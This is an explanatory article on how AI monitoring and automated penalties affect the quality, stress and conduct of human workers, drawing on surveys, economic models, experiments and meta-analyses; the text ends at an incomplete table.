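# Effects of AI monitoring and penalty on the quality of human work

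## What AI monitoring and penalties at work consist of

AI monitoring is the automated observation and scoring of a person's work by software that classifies, predicts or judges. It is one form of what researchers call electronic performance monitoring, which is any use of technology to observe job performance, with or without AI. Computer scientists were already writing about the spread of "computerized performance monitoring and control systems" in 1986, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Supporters at the time expected more accurate assessments of productivity, while critics expected stress and a faster pace of work.

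Employers' hopes for monitoring have changed little. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, suggests in Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) that company leaders may expect close surveillance to identify top performers, raise efficiency or improve safety. Employers often attach a penalty to the result. From here on, "penalty" means any consequence of a score or flag that a worker wants to avoid: lost pay, discipline, dismissal, lost access to work, or correction in front of others.

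### From record to consequence

Monitoring with a penalty works in four steps. A device or program records something about the work, a system scores the record, a person or program compares the score with a standard, and a consequence follows. An error at an early step affects the later ones, so a worker can lose pay because a program transcribed a word incorrectly.

The recording step captures different things in different workplaces. *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 review by the US Government Accountability Office that draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations, lists cameras, screenshots, and keyboard and mouse tracking for offices, speed and braking sensors for drivers, and scanners and wearable devices for warehouses. The Stack, a technology news site, relayed the account of one technology employee whose company computer had a webcam that had to stay on except during breaks,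 while AI searched the picture for violations. The employee knew what some of the violations were, but apparently not all of them.

Call centres show the scoring step best, because a conversation has no obvious unit to count. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes AI assistants that listen to calls, track their tone, emotion and content to measure the worker's performance, and suggest in real time what to say next. Such scores are judgements, and they can produce false flags, cases in which the monitor marks correct work as wrong. One researcher told GAO that tone-recognition software could mark workers down for not sounding cheerful on calls where cheerfulness would be out of place. Another said that such tools may overcount departures from the script when the worker has an accent.

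Employers judge workers' scores against a standard, which in warehouses is often a rate. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions conveyor-belt scanners that tracked whether workers inspected hundreds of items an hour. Other employers compare workers with the average of their colleagues. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, opens with a paraphrased Reddit post about warehouse, delivery and call-centre staff. According to the post, those slower than average face discipline, so everyone gives up some quality and safety to improve their times, and the average gets faster. Under such a rule, some people fall short however well the whole group works. Researchers also warned GAO that the group whose productivity sets the target may contain too few older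 workers, women or workers with disabilities.

The consequence can be informal. Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist interviewed by the Associated Press, adjusted medication for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, often through an interpreter. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. The software may only have counted minutes, leaving a manager to decide how long was too long and to criticise her for it. Other workers face heavier consequences. GAO's list ranges from reprimands and low evaluations to lower pay, reduced hours and termination, and eight of the 11 organisations it interviewed said that employers could make such decisions from surveillance data without human review.

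### What AI adds to older monitoring

Older systems mostly counted things such as keystrokes, minutes on the phone and items scanned. Where the work called for judgement, a supervisor listened to a few calls or read a few files and inferred the quality of the rest. AI makes it practical to check every item. Careless workers can no longer hope that the supervisor will happen to sample only their good work, but checking everything also produces more false flags. For example, if an agent handled 60 calls a day, all correctly, and the software wrongly flagged 2% of correct calls, the agent would get more than one false flag per working day on average. A supervisor with the same error rate who checked five calls a month would wrongly flag the agent about once every ten months.

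AI can also evaluate free text and speech, which older systems could store but could hardly evaluate. Employers can use it to score courtesy, empathy and the content of advice. This shifts monitoring from quantities that worker and employer can both verify, such as the length of a call, to qualities that reasonable people disagree about.

The third thing AI adds is speed. In 2026, Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot built into staff headsets. Knowable Magazine reports that it tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you" and alerts staff when a soda fountain runs low. Workers who get a flag during a task can still prevent or fix the mistake, whereas a monthly score can only be used to punish it. However, the flag can also interrupt someone during difficult work.

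In practice, AI is hard to separate from simpler software, which affects the statistics. A timer on a phone system needs no AI, and a ranking on a dashboard may use only simple arithmetic.

### How common it is

The large surveys cover electronic monitoring or automated management in general, and none isolates AI monitoring. Few workers could say whether the program that scores them uses AI. The figures below therefore describe these broader categories, not AI monitoring alone.

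The broadest recent source for the United States is the American Job Quality Survey, a joint project of labour researchers, Gallup and two other organisations. In January and February 2025, it surveyed 18,429 adults who had worked for pay in the previous week. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth reports that 12% of employees said their employer used technology to monitor their performance "a lot", 14% said "some" and 16% "a little", about 42% in total. Another 40% reported none and 17% did not know. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reports a similar result from a July 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, in which 36.8% reported electronic monitoring of their productivity at least some of the time. When cameras, location tracking and work devices were included, 68.5% reported some kind of monitoring.

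The European Union has a much larger survey. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, report telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 member states, carried out in late 2024 and early 2025 for the European Commission's research service. Their results thin out along the chain from record to consequence:

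| Step | Practice | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Digital tracking of working hours | 37% |
| Recording | Monitoring of calls or e-mails | 12% |
| Recording | Monitoring of keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% |
| Scoring and comparing | Automatic ranking against colleagues | 12% |
| Consequence | Automatic points or prizes for meeting targets | 13% |
| Consequence | Possible automatic cancellation of shifts after a low rating | 7% |

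*A new world of work*, which presents the first findings of the EU agency Eurofound's 2024 working conditions survey, reports that about 17% of workers said a computer programme monitors their work performance to a large or some extent. In financial services, the share was 35%. This is probably the closest official European measure of AI monitoring as defined above, though it also covers software that only counts.

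Managers report far more use of these tools. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said that their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The definition explains much of the gap with the lower reports, since a program that allocates shifts counts, and a firm's tool may affect only some of its staff. The summary brief, OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, notes that the tools are not necessarily AI. It also reports that, across the six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*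 (2025), a statement from the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, puts the share of US firms that monitor speech at 55%.

Automated penalties are much rarer than monitoring, but these counts exclude cases where a manager reads a dashboard and issues a warning. Workers can feel at risk either way. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, reports on a survey of 4,014 Californians from 2022 and 2023. Among those in work, 38% said their employer tracked how fast they worked, and 24% feared losing their job over their pace or over taking breaks. Among people who found work through an app, the shares were 59% and 34%. The survey predates the current generation of AI tools.

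Workers may well underreport monitoring, because they may not know about all of it. Only about half of the respondents to the EU survey said their employer had explicitly informed them of its monitoring practices.

In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report on software that monitors workers, commonly nicknamed "bossware". According to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report compiles first-hand accounts from 25 California workers in fields that include healthcare, warehousing, software engineering and hospitality, and catalogues dozens of monitoring platforms. It concludes that such software is widespread across industries, especially the kind that collects biometric data such as facial features, eye movement or voice. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the coalition's member organisations,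 told Lansing that the report includes workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. Twenty-five accounts from a coalition that campaigns for regulation cannot establish how common any of this is, but they do show how penalties can go wrong in ways that a survey question would miss.

### What counts as quality

Judging whether monitoring improved or damaged work requires more than one measure of quality. The simplest is the error rate, the share of items a person gets wrong. Error composition is how those mistakes divide between types, such as wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. Quantity also matters, because a person who does twice as many items at the same error rate makes twice as many mistakes, and a person who slows down may make fewer. Quality also includes the parts of the job that no one measures. GAO heard that productivity tools often leave out research,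 reading and helping colleagues. Duong's time with an interpreter presumably showed up in her record only as a long appointment.

Describing error composition requires two more terms, which psychologists take from signal detection theory, the study of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. For example, an inspector might sort 1,000 machine parts, of which 900 are good and 100 are faulty. She rates how faulty each part looks on a scale where good parts average 0 and faulty parts average 2. Both sets of ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distributions overlap, so some good parts look worse than some faulty ones. She can only choose a cut-off and reject every part that looks worse than that.

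The cut-off is her decision threshold: how sure she must be before choosing one answer over the other. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell the two kinds of part apart, wherever the threshold lies. In this model it equals the distance between the two averages, here 2, and one can calculate it from her decisions alone:

d′ = z(share of faulty parts she rejects) − z(share of good parts she rejects)

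where z turns a proportion into the matching position on the standard normal curve. The table gives the errors to expect, in round numbers.

| Inspector | Good parts rejected | Faulty parts accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, cut-off at 0.5 (rejects on slight suspicion) | 278 | 7 | 285 |
| Sensitivity 2, cut-off at 1 | 143 | 16 | 159 |
| Sensitivity 2, cut-off at 1.5 (rejects only when fairly sure) | 60 | 31 | 91 |
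| Sensitivity 3, cut-off at 1.5 | 60 | 7 | 67 |

The top three rows describe the same inspector with the same sensitivity to faults. When she raises her cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, her error rate falls from 28.5% to 9.1%, because most parts are good and she now wrongly rejects fewer of them. But the number of faulty parts that reach customers more than quadruples. That trade is an improvement for shirt buttons and a disaster for brake components, yet a monitor that reported only total errors would record progress in both cases. In the bottom row, the inspector is more sensitive to faults, so fewer faulty parts get through and no more good ones are wasted. A penalty for one type of mistake gives her a reason to move her cut-off, but whether it can also improve her sensitivity is harder to answer.

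### People who check AI, and the AI that checks them

A growing group of workers are in the same position as the inspector, but they check the output of an AI system instead of parts. These human overseers are assigned to check the output and to correct or stop it, and an override is a decision to reject or change it. Law creates some of these jobs. SB 947, one of the laws covered in KQED's *California's New AI 'Bossware' Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026), bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire people without human oversight, so someone has to look at the software's recommendations. Accepting a wrong output corresponds to passing a faulty part, and overriding a correct one corresponds to scrapping a good part. The overseer's threshold is how much doubt it takes before she overrides.

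An employer can also put the overseer under AI monitoring. Suppose an insurer's AI proposes a decision on each claim and a claims handler approves or overrides it. A second AI system records each of her rulings and how long it took, scores the ruling by whether it matches the system's own decision on the claim, and compares her agreement rate with a minimum. If her rate falls below the minimum, she loses access to the better-paid cases. This arrangement has all four steps of the chain, but the standard is now another AI system's decision. When both systems make the same mistake on a claim and the handler catches it, her correct override counts against her as a false flag, even though the insurer employs her to catch such mistakes.

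Content moderators and data workers, who judge posts and label or correct material for AI systems, are probably the closest large group to this arrangement today. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, is one of three reports on these workers. The series draws on conversations centred on Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia, and one report covers how algorithmic management shapes the workers' lives on the job. The US and EU surveys above do not count overseers separately, so the number who work under a second AI system is unknown.

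## How the threat of a penalty changes effort

Economists usually explain the effect of a penalty with a deterrence model, in which a worker takes care when avoiding the expected penalties is worth more to her than the effort of taking care. The model fits both a parts inspector and a claims handler who checks an AI system's decisions, since both can examine an item more closely and both lose something when the monitor flags a mistake. Two other theories predict that the same penalty can make work worse, either because workers put less effort into whatever the monitor does not score or because they stop doing willingly what they now do under threat.

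### The deterrence model

Suppose that careful work costs a worker 1 unit per item, in whatever she would accept in exchange for the time and concentration. Care cuts her errors from 10% to 2%. The monitor catches a share d of errors, its detection rate, and each caught error brings a penalty F. Per item, she expects to lose 0.10 × d × F without care and 0.02 × d × F with it, so care pays when

0.08 × d × F > 1, which means F > 12.5 ÷ d

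A supervisor who samples a few files might catch 5% of errors. The penalty must then exceed 250 times the effort of doing one item carefully. If software reads every file and catches 90% of errors, a penalty of about 14 times that effort is enough.

A careful worker need not lose when software replaces a supervisor's spot checks, if the penalty falls to match. She makes 20 errors in 1,000 items. On average, the supervisor catches one, for a penalty of 250, while the software catches 18, at about 14 each, for about the same total. Most people would prefer the 18 small penalties, because a single large one depends on luck and may be more than they can bear. Many employers could not impose a penalty of 250, because a worker who faces it can quit. In the model, the gains from AI monitoring are therefore largest where supervisors checked so little work that no realistic penalty could make care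 worthwhile. But if an employer installs the software and keeps the penalty at 250, the careful worker's expected loss rises to 4,500 per 1,000 items.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that the worker knows the detection rate and the penalty, or at least has beliefs about them. An employer who monitors secretly can punish workers but cannot deter them. The second is that taking care reduces errors. If most errors come from a badly designed form, and care cuts them only from 10% to 9%, the penalty at 90% detection has to exceed 111 before care is worthwhile for the worker. Below that level, the employer collects penalties and gets the same work as before.

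### What false flags do to the incentive

Real monitors also produce false flags. Let a be the false-flag rate, the share of correct items that get one. A careless worker now gets a flag on 0.10 × d + 0.90 × a of her items and a careful one on 0.02 × d + 0.98 × a. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the penalty gives the incentive to take care:

0.08 × F × (d − a)

With a detection rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 5%, the penalty needed to make care worthwhile rises only from 13.9 to 14.7. An employer who looked at the incentive alone might conclude that false flags hardly matter. The flags that workers actually receive give a different impression:

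| Per 1,000 items | Flags for real errors | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful worker | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Careless worker | 90 | 45 | 33% |

The careful worker gets slightly more false flags than the careless one, because she does more correct work for the monitor to misjudge. At a penalty of 14.7, she loses about 985 units in penalties per 1,000 items, almost as much as the care itself costs her. She would lose 250 if the monitor never flagged correct work. She still has a reason to be careful, since carelessness would cost her even more, but the false flags also give her a much stronger reason to look for another job.

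False flags do more damage when their rate differs between workers. Suppose that call-scoring software misjudges one worker's accent, so that her false-flag rate is 30% while her colleagues' is 5%. At the same penalty of 14.7, taking care lowers her expected penalty by only 0.71 units per item, less than the 1 unit of effort it takes. A penalty just large enough to keep her colleagues careful is therefore too small to make care worthwhile for her. If she takes care anyway, she gets 312 flags per 1,000 items, more than twice as many as a careless colleague, and a manager who reads only the totals will think she is the worst worker on the team.

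If the false-flag rate exceeded the detection rate, the worker would lose money by taking care. This happens to the claims handler on cases where both AI systems make the same mistake, though it seems unlikely across a whole job.

### A call centre that varied its audits

In a 2002 paper, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor tested the deterrence model on employees at work. The employees telephoned people to ask for donations and earned more when they succeeded, so they had a reason to report pledges nobody had made. The company checked for false reports by calling back some of the supposed donors. The researchers had the company vary the audit rate that employees experienced, then measured how much false reporting followed.

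Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, summarise the result as support for the "rational cheater" hypothesis, that people cheat when they benefit from it. The exception was employees who thought the employer treated them fairly, who did not respond to the changes in monitoring. Those who cheated more when audits became less frequent were mainly people who thought the employer treated them badly.

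This finding suggests that the gain from monitoring depends on who is being watched, which makes it among the most useful for an employer deciding whether to monitor. More audits would do little to increase honesty in a workforce that feels well treated, and rather more in a resentful one. But the researchers varied only the audits and could not vary people's opinions of the company. Someone inclined to cheat may also be inclined to think badly of an employer, so treating that person better might change nothing. The study also measured deliberate false reporting, which responds to incentives more readily than honest mistakes do.

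Still, the result makes the 73% figure more worrying. Careful workers who find that most of their flags are wrong have reason to think the employer is unfair. If that opinion affects how they behave when nobody is checking, false flags could cause some of the cheating the monitor is meant to catch.

### Work that the monitor does not score

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that rewarding or penalizing the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part, because both compete for the same time and attention. Their multitask analysis is the standard one for jobs with several parts.

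A support agent might have ten spare minutes per case to divide between keeping an accurate record, which software scores, and making sure the customer's problem is solved, which nobody scores. Returns diminish, with x minutes on either task producing √x units of quality. If she gives the tasks equal weight, she spends five minutes on each. If a penalty for bad records then doubles the weight she puts on the record, she spends eight minutes on it and two on the customer. The quality of the record rises by 26%, so her software score clearly improves, but the quality of the help falls by 37% and the sum of the two falls by 5%.

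Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important part of a job may do better with weak incentives on the rest, and in some cases with a flat wage. This conclusion depends on the tasks competing for the agent's effort. If the agent responds to the penalty by working harder overall, she may still spend five minutes on the customer. Accurate records may also help her solve problems, in which case a penalty for inaccurate records improves her work on both tasks.

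AI monitoring changes how much of the job remains unmeasured. Software that scores the content and tone of a call covers work that a simple timer leaves out, which is an advantage under the multitask argument if the scores reflect the quality of that work. If the software scores scripted cheerfulness as help, it measures cheerfulness and leaves help unmeasured. Workers can also game a score by raising it without improving even the measured part of the job.

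A field experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, tested the argument on students hired to identify euro coins. The researchers monitored how well the students identified the coins and penalised mistakes, with harsh incentives for some participants and milder ones for others. They did not monitor punctuality or theft. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the incentives were harsh, but it made people substantially less punctual under both kinds of incentive. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of participants stole.

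The results under harsh monitoring fit the multitask argument well, since the measured part of the work improved and an unmeasured part got worse. The results under mild monitoring fit less well. Quality did not improve, so it is unclear where the effort students had put into arriving on time went instead. A more natural reading is that the monitoring put the students off and made them less willing to oblige the people who had hired them. Mild monitoring was the worst policy in this experiment, because the employer lost punctuality and gained nothing in return.

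### Crowding out

Crowding out is a loss of willing effort caused by control or a penalty. The economist Bruno Frey applied the idea to monitoring at work in 1993. He argued that monitoring disciplines workers, as in the deterrence model, but also crowds out willing effort, because workers may take close checking as a sign of distrust. He expected discipline to dominate where worker and employer hardly know each other, and crowding out to dominate where the relationship is personal.

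One can add this to the deterrence model by giving the worker some willingness v to do good work for its own sake. She then takes care when v + 0.08 × F × (d − a) exceeds 1. Suppose v is 1.2, so that she is careful without any penalty, but introducing a penalty of any size lowers it to 0.5. With the monitor described above, a penalty of 5 adds 0.34, bringing the total to only 0.84, so she stops taking care. A penalty of 8 adds 0.54 and makes her careful again. With crowding out, small penalties therefore risk reducing care, while large ones can work, although the employer then pays for monitoring to get care that it used to get free.

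The early evidence came from surveys of managers. Dickinson and Villeval report that Frey and Harry Barkema found that managers worked fewer hours when their chief executive monitored them more closely, but more hours when the closer monitoring came from a parent company that supervised them impersonally. Frey had predicted this pattern, but hours are a crude measure of effort, and the surveys could not rule out other differences between the two groups as the explanation.

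#### Minimum requirements

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) studied the question in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up. Another, the principal, gained two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum (5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session) or let the agent choose freely. A selfish agent gives exactly the minimum if there is one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set a minimum.

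Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. With a minimum of 10, agents gave about 17.5 points on average, compared with about 23 when the principal set none. Most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A stricter minimum recovered some of the loss by forcing the least generous agents to give more, so the principal's payoff first fell and then rose as control tightened, much as in the example of the two penalties.

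Later results have been less striking. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the laboratory evidence from different countries as mixed. The share of people who dislike control varies between studies, and so does whether the hidden costs outweigh the benefits. One study they cite, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), repeated the low and medium minimums four times and found that the hidden costs were usually too small to cancel the gains from control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer suspect that a country's institutions affect how people react, but note that systematic evidence was missing. The game also differs from a monitored job, because the principal sets a minimum but never observes, scores or punishes anyone, and the agent's "effort" is a transfer of points.

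#### Audits with a penalty

Dickinson and Villeval used a task closer to a real job. They recruited 182 students in Lyon, half as principals and half as agents, to play 20 rounds. In each round, the principal chose the probability of an audit and the agent, who knew that probability, had one minute to climb a hidden curve on a screen by clicking. Fast steps cost the agent points. The agent earned 100 points if there was no audit or if an audit found a height of at least 75, 60 points if it found a height between 40 and 75, and 20 points if it found a lower height. Reaching 75 cost 20 points on average.

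In the deterrence model with a penalty of 40, a selfish agent should climb to 75 if the audit probability is at least 0.5, which makes the expected penalty at least 20, and should otherwise stop at 40. Agents averaged about 70, although principals set an average probability of only about 0.37. Self-interest explains some of this, because on the easier curves 75 cost much less than 20 points. But about a quarter of agents reached 75 even when the principal had ruled out an audit and they had no money to gain by it. That figure is rough, because principals ruled out an audit in only 53 of 1,820 cases. Audits also worked as a deterrent, since 4% of agents stopped below 40 when an audit was possible, compared with 18% when it was not.

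To test Frey's distinction, Dickinson and Villeval ran ten rounds with anonymous pairs that changed every round and ten with fixed pairs who had first spent five minutes getting to know each other. In some sessions the principal earned more when the agent climbed higher, and in others the principal received a flat fee. Crowding out appeared only when the pair knew each other and the principal profited from the agent's work. In the anonymous pairs of those sessions, each extra ten percentage points of audit probability was associated with about 1.1 more units of height. In the fixed pairs, crowding out almost exactly offset the gain from monitoring, so more monitoring made no difference on average.

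Researchers often cite the study, which became a journal article in 2008, as evidence that monitoring reduces effort once it exceeds a certain level. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) does so, for example. The figures in the 2004 version support this claim only weakly. Output in the fixed pairs fell as audits became more likely, and above a probability of 0.5 it was lower than in the anonymous pairs, but that gap was significant only at the 14% level, not the usual 5%. Output also recovered when an audit was certain or nearly so. Software that checks every item makes an audit certain, so even a real threshold would not show that complete monitoring reduces effort.

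Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the fixed pairs, because principals monitored more after seeing low output. A lazy agent would attract heavy monitoring, which would make it look as though monitoring had made the agent lazy. This probably does not explain the whole result. Principals raised the audit probability by only about two percentage points for every ten-unit drop in output, and principals on a flat fee made a similar adjustment without any sign of crowding out in their sessions. Dickinson and Villeval's explanation is that agents resented close monitoring by someone who stood to profit from it, but accepted it from someone who seemed only to be enforcing a rule.

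An employer usually profits from the work it monitors, and there is often a manager behind the software, as there was for Lannie Duong, the clinic pharmacist. Frey's theory therefore may not favour AI monitoring, even though software that applies one rule to everybody is a fairly abstract supervisor. Only a direct comparison can show whether people resent the software as they would resent a suspicious boss.

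#### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini counted the late parents for four weeks, and then six of the centres introduced a fine of about three dollars for parents more than ten minutes late. Lateness in those centres almost doubled. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine, but lateness stayed high.

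The usual explanation is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now saw the fine as a low price for extra care. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require parents' motives to change. The parents' original agreement with the centre did not state what would happen if they came late, and they may have feared something worse than a three-dollar fine, such as losing their child's place. On this reading, parents learned from the fine that the centre was lenient, which lowered the *expected* penalty, so the deterrence model also predicts more lateness. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still knew the centre was lenient.

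A French city later got the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 municipal after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The city had included parents in the working group that designed the fine. It justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff and said little about the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

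Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but comparing one city before and after the change cannot separate their effects. The threat of exclusion alone might have been enough to reduce lateness, since no parent could mistake it for a price. Only about 0.6% of pickups were late before the change, so the fall may partly reflect the behaviour of a few families. Still, the French case shows that fines do not always have the effect found in Haifa.

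The parents fined in Haifa were customers, and the comparison with employees holds only for some penalties. A deduction of two euros for each skipped step in a call script is much like the Haifa fine, and a busy agent may decide that skipping the step is worth the money. That choice is harder to make when warnings lead to dismissal after the third offence, because the agent can make it only a few times before she loses her job.

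### When the models predict better or worse work

| Model | A penalty improves work when | A penalty makes work worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Workers know about it, care reduces errors, and the monitor catches far more errors than it invents | The monitor flags correct work more often than it flags errors |
| Multitask | The monitor scores everything that matters, or care in one task helps the others | Scored and unscored tasks compete for the same time |
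| Crowding out | Workers had little willing effort to lose, or the penalty is large enough to replace it | Willing workers read the penalty as distrust, or as a price worth paying |

These models can all apply in the same workplace, and an employer can sometimes tell from the results which one dominates. If the scored work improves while the unscored work gets worse, workers have probably shifted effort from one to the other, and the employer can remedy this by scoring more of the job or penalising less. If both get worse, resentment is the more likely cause, and scoring more of the job could make it worse. If nothing changes, the workers may not know about the penalty, may be unable to reduce their errors, or may already have been doing their best, as the contented call-centre employees perhaps were.

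The models also differ on the effect of removing the penalty. In the basic deterrence model, a worker returns to her previous effort, so a trial of AI monitoring costs little more than the software. But if the penalty has crowded out willing effort, or workers have learned from it how little they stand to lose, they may keep working at the lower level, as the Haifa parents kept arriving late. An employer whose staff already work carefully therefore risks more by trying a penalty than one whose staff do not, and has less to gain.

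## Effects on performance, stress and health across studies

In theory, monitoring can improve or damage work, depending on the job and the worker. Researchers have used meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to larger ones, to find out which happens more often. On average, monitored people are slightly more stressed than unmonitored people and perform about as well. But results vary widely between workplaces, and in two large field studies monitoring clearly improved people's conduct at work.

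### The average effects

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a 2020 draft by Ravid, White and colleagues, combined 73 independent samples with 17,512 people and found that monitored people did their assigned tasks slightly better. The team's larger published analysis, with 94 independent samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found higher stress whatever the form of monitoring. Working separately, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* and also found more stress and no gain in performance.

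Both groups express effects as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when monitoring and the outcome are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval in brackets is roughly the range of averages that would fit the data. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker scores higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, assuming groups of equal size and normally distributed scores. This chance would be 50% if monitoring made no difference.

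| Outcome | Analysis | r (95% interval) | Monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 56% |
| All performance | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 53% |
| All performance | Siegel and colleagues | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 49% |
| Stress | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 61% |
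| Stress | Siegel and colleagues | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 56% |
| Job satisfaction | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | 49% |
| Job satisfaction | Siegel and colleagues | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 44% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Siegel and colleagues | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 55% |

The effects on stress are small. Siegel and colleagues argue that they can still do serious harm, because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people might also get used to being monitored, and a short experiment cannot show which happens.

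Siegel and colleagues also analysed the quality and quantity of work separately. The average effect was −0.01 for both, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.10 for quality and −0.08 to 0.07 for quantity. These results show no sign that monitored people typically trade accuracy for speed, or the reverse. The mix of errors could still change even if the average doesn't.

Monitoring can affect performance in some settings even though its average effect is near zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If these effects follow a normal curve, the correlation between monitoring and performance would be 0.10 or higher (better performance) in about 14% of settings and −0.10 or lower (worse performance) in about 18%. An employer therefore can't predict much about its own workplace from the average alone.

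The two groups' figures differ more on how much the effect on stress varies. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, sampling and measurement error could account for about three quarters of the variation between samples, which suggests that monitoring is stressful in most forms. Siegel and colleagues' standard deviation for the effect on stress is 0.18. Again assuming a normal curve, monitored people would be less stressed in roughly a quarter of settings.

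### Experiments and surveys

Much of the uncertainty about stress comes from a difference between laboratory and field studies. Siegel and colleagues found no effect of monitoring on stress in the laboratory (r = 0.00, from −0.11 to 0.10), but a clear correlation in the field (r = 0.16, from 0.10 to 0.23). The laboratory studies were almost all experiments, in which researchers decide who is monitored, so a difference in stress would be an effect of the monitoring. Most of the field studies were surveys or comparisons between groups that may have differed in ways other than monitoring.

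Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. Some of the tasks were far from ordinary employment. One experiment had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and another had them make paper aeroplanes. Many participants could neither gain nor lose pay through the monitoring. The field correlation, however, may be too high, because employers may monitor most closely in jobs that are stressful anyway, and people who feel under pressure may notice and report more monitoring. The effect in real jobs is probably above zero, but 0.16 is not a reliable measure of the harm that monitoring causes.

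The result for counterproductive behaviour needs even more caution. Such behaviour includes working less than agreed, wasting an employer's resources and humiliating a colleague. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate, an explanation similar to crowding out. But only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, so the link may instead arise because employers who have trouble with misconduct install monitoring. The studies also relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues, and people may not admit to everything they do.

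Field experiments would avoid most of these problems, but Siegel and colleagues' collection includes only three. In one (Gosnell and colleagues, 2020), airline captains used less fuel when monitored, especially when they had a target to meet. Across all the field studies, including the non-experimental ones, the average effect on performance was 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11), so a small gain in real workplaces remains possible.

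Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and Siegel and colleagues last searched for new ones in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the studies took place in laboratories or call centres. Siegel and colleagues add that researchers had not established how consequences such as layoffs or lower pay change the effects of monitoring. The averages therefore describe the effect of being watched better than the effect of facing a penalty, and they cannot show how workers respond when AI scores every conversation.

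### Which features change the effect

The clearest results in the 2020 draft by Ravid and colleagues concern workers' attitudes, such as satisfaction, commitment and sense of fair treatment. Attitudes were better when employers told workers more about the monitoring (r = 0.24, from 0.10 to 0.39) and when workers had some control over how and when it took place (r = 0.24, from 0.12 to 0.36). More invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (r = −0.17, from −0.25 to −0.08). Ravid and colleagues count monitoring as more invasive when it covers more of what people do, identifies individuals instead of groups, or leaves workers less control.

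There is less evidence on performance. In six samples with 1,153 people, more invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22, from −0.42 to −0.01). On the assumptions used in the table above, the more invasively monitored of two workers would do better fewer than four times in ten. But the interval almost reaches zero, so the real difference could be negligible. Transparency seems to improve how workers feel about monitoring, but it is unclear whether it also improves their work, because the interval for its correlation with performance (0.10, from −0.06 to 0.25) includes zero.

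Both groups also compared the reasons that employers or experimenters gave for monitoring:

| Stated purpose | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft: assigned tasks | Siegel and colleagues: all performance |
|---|---|---|
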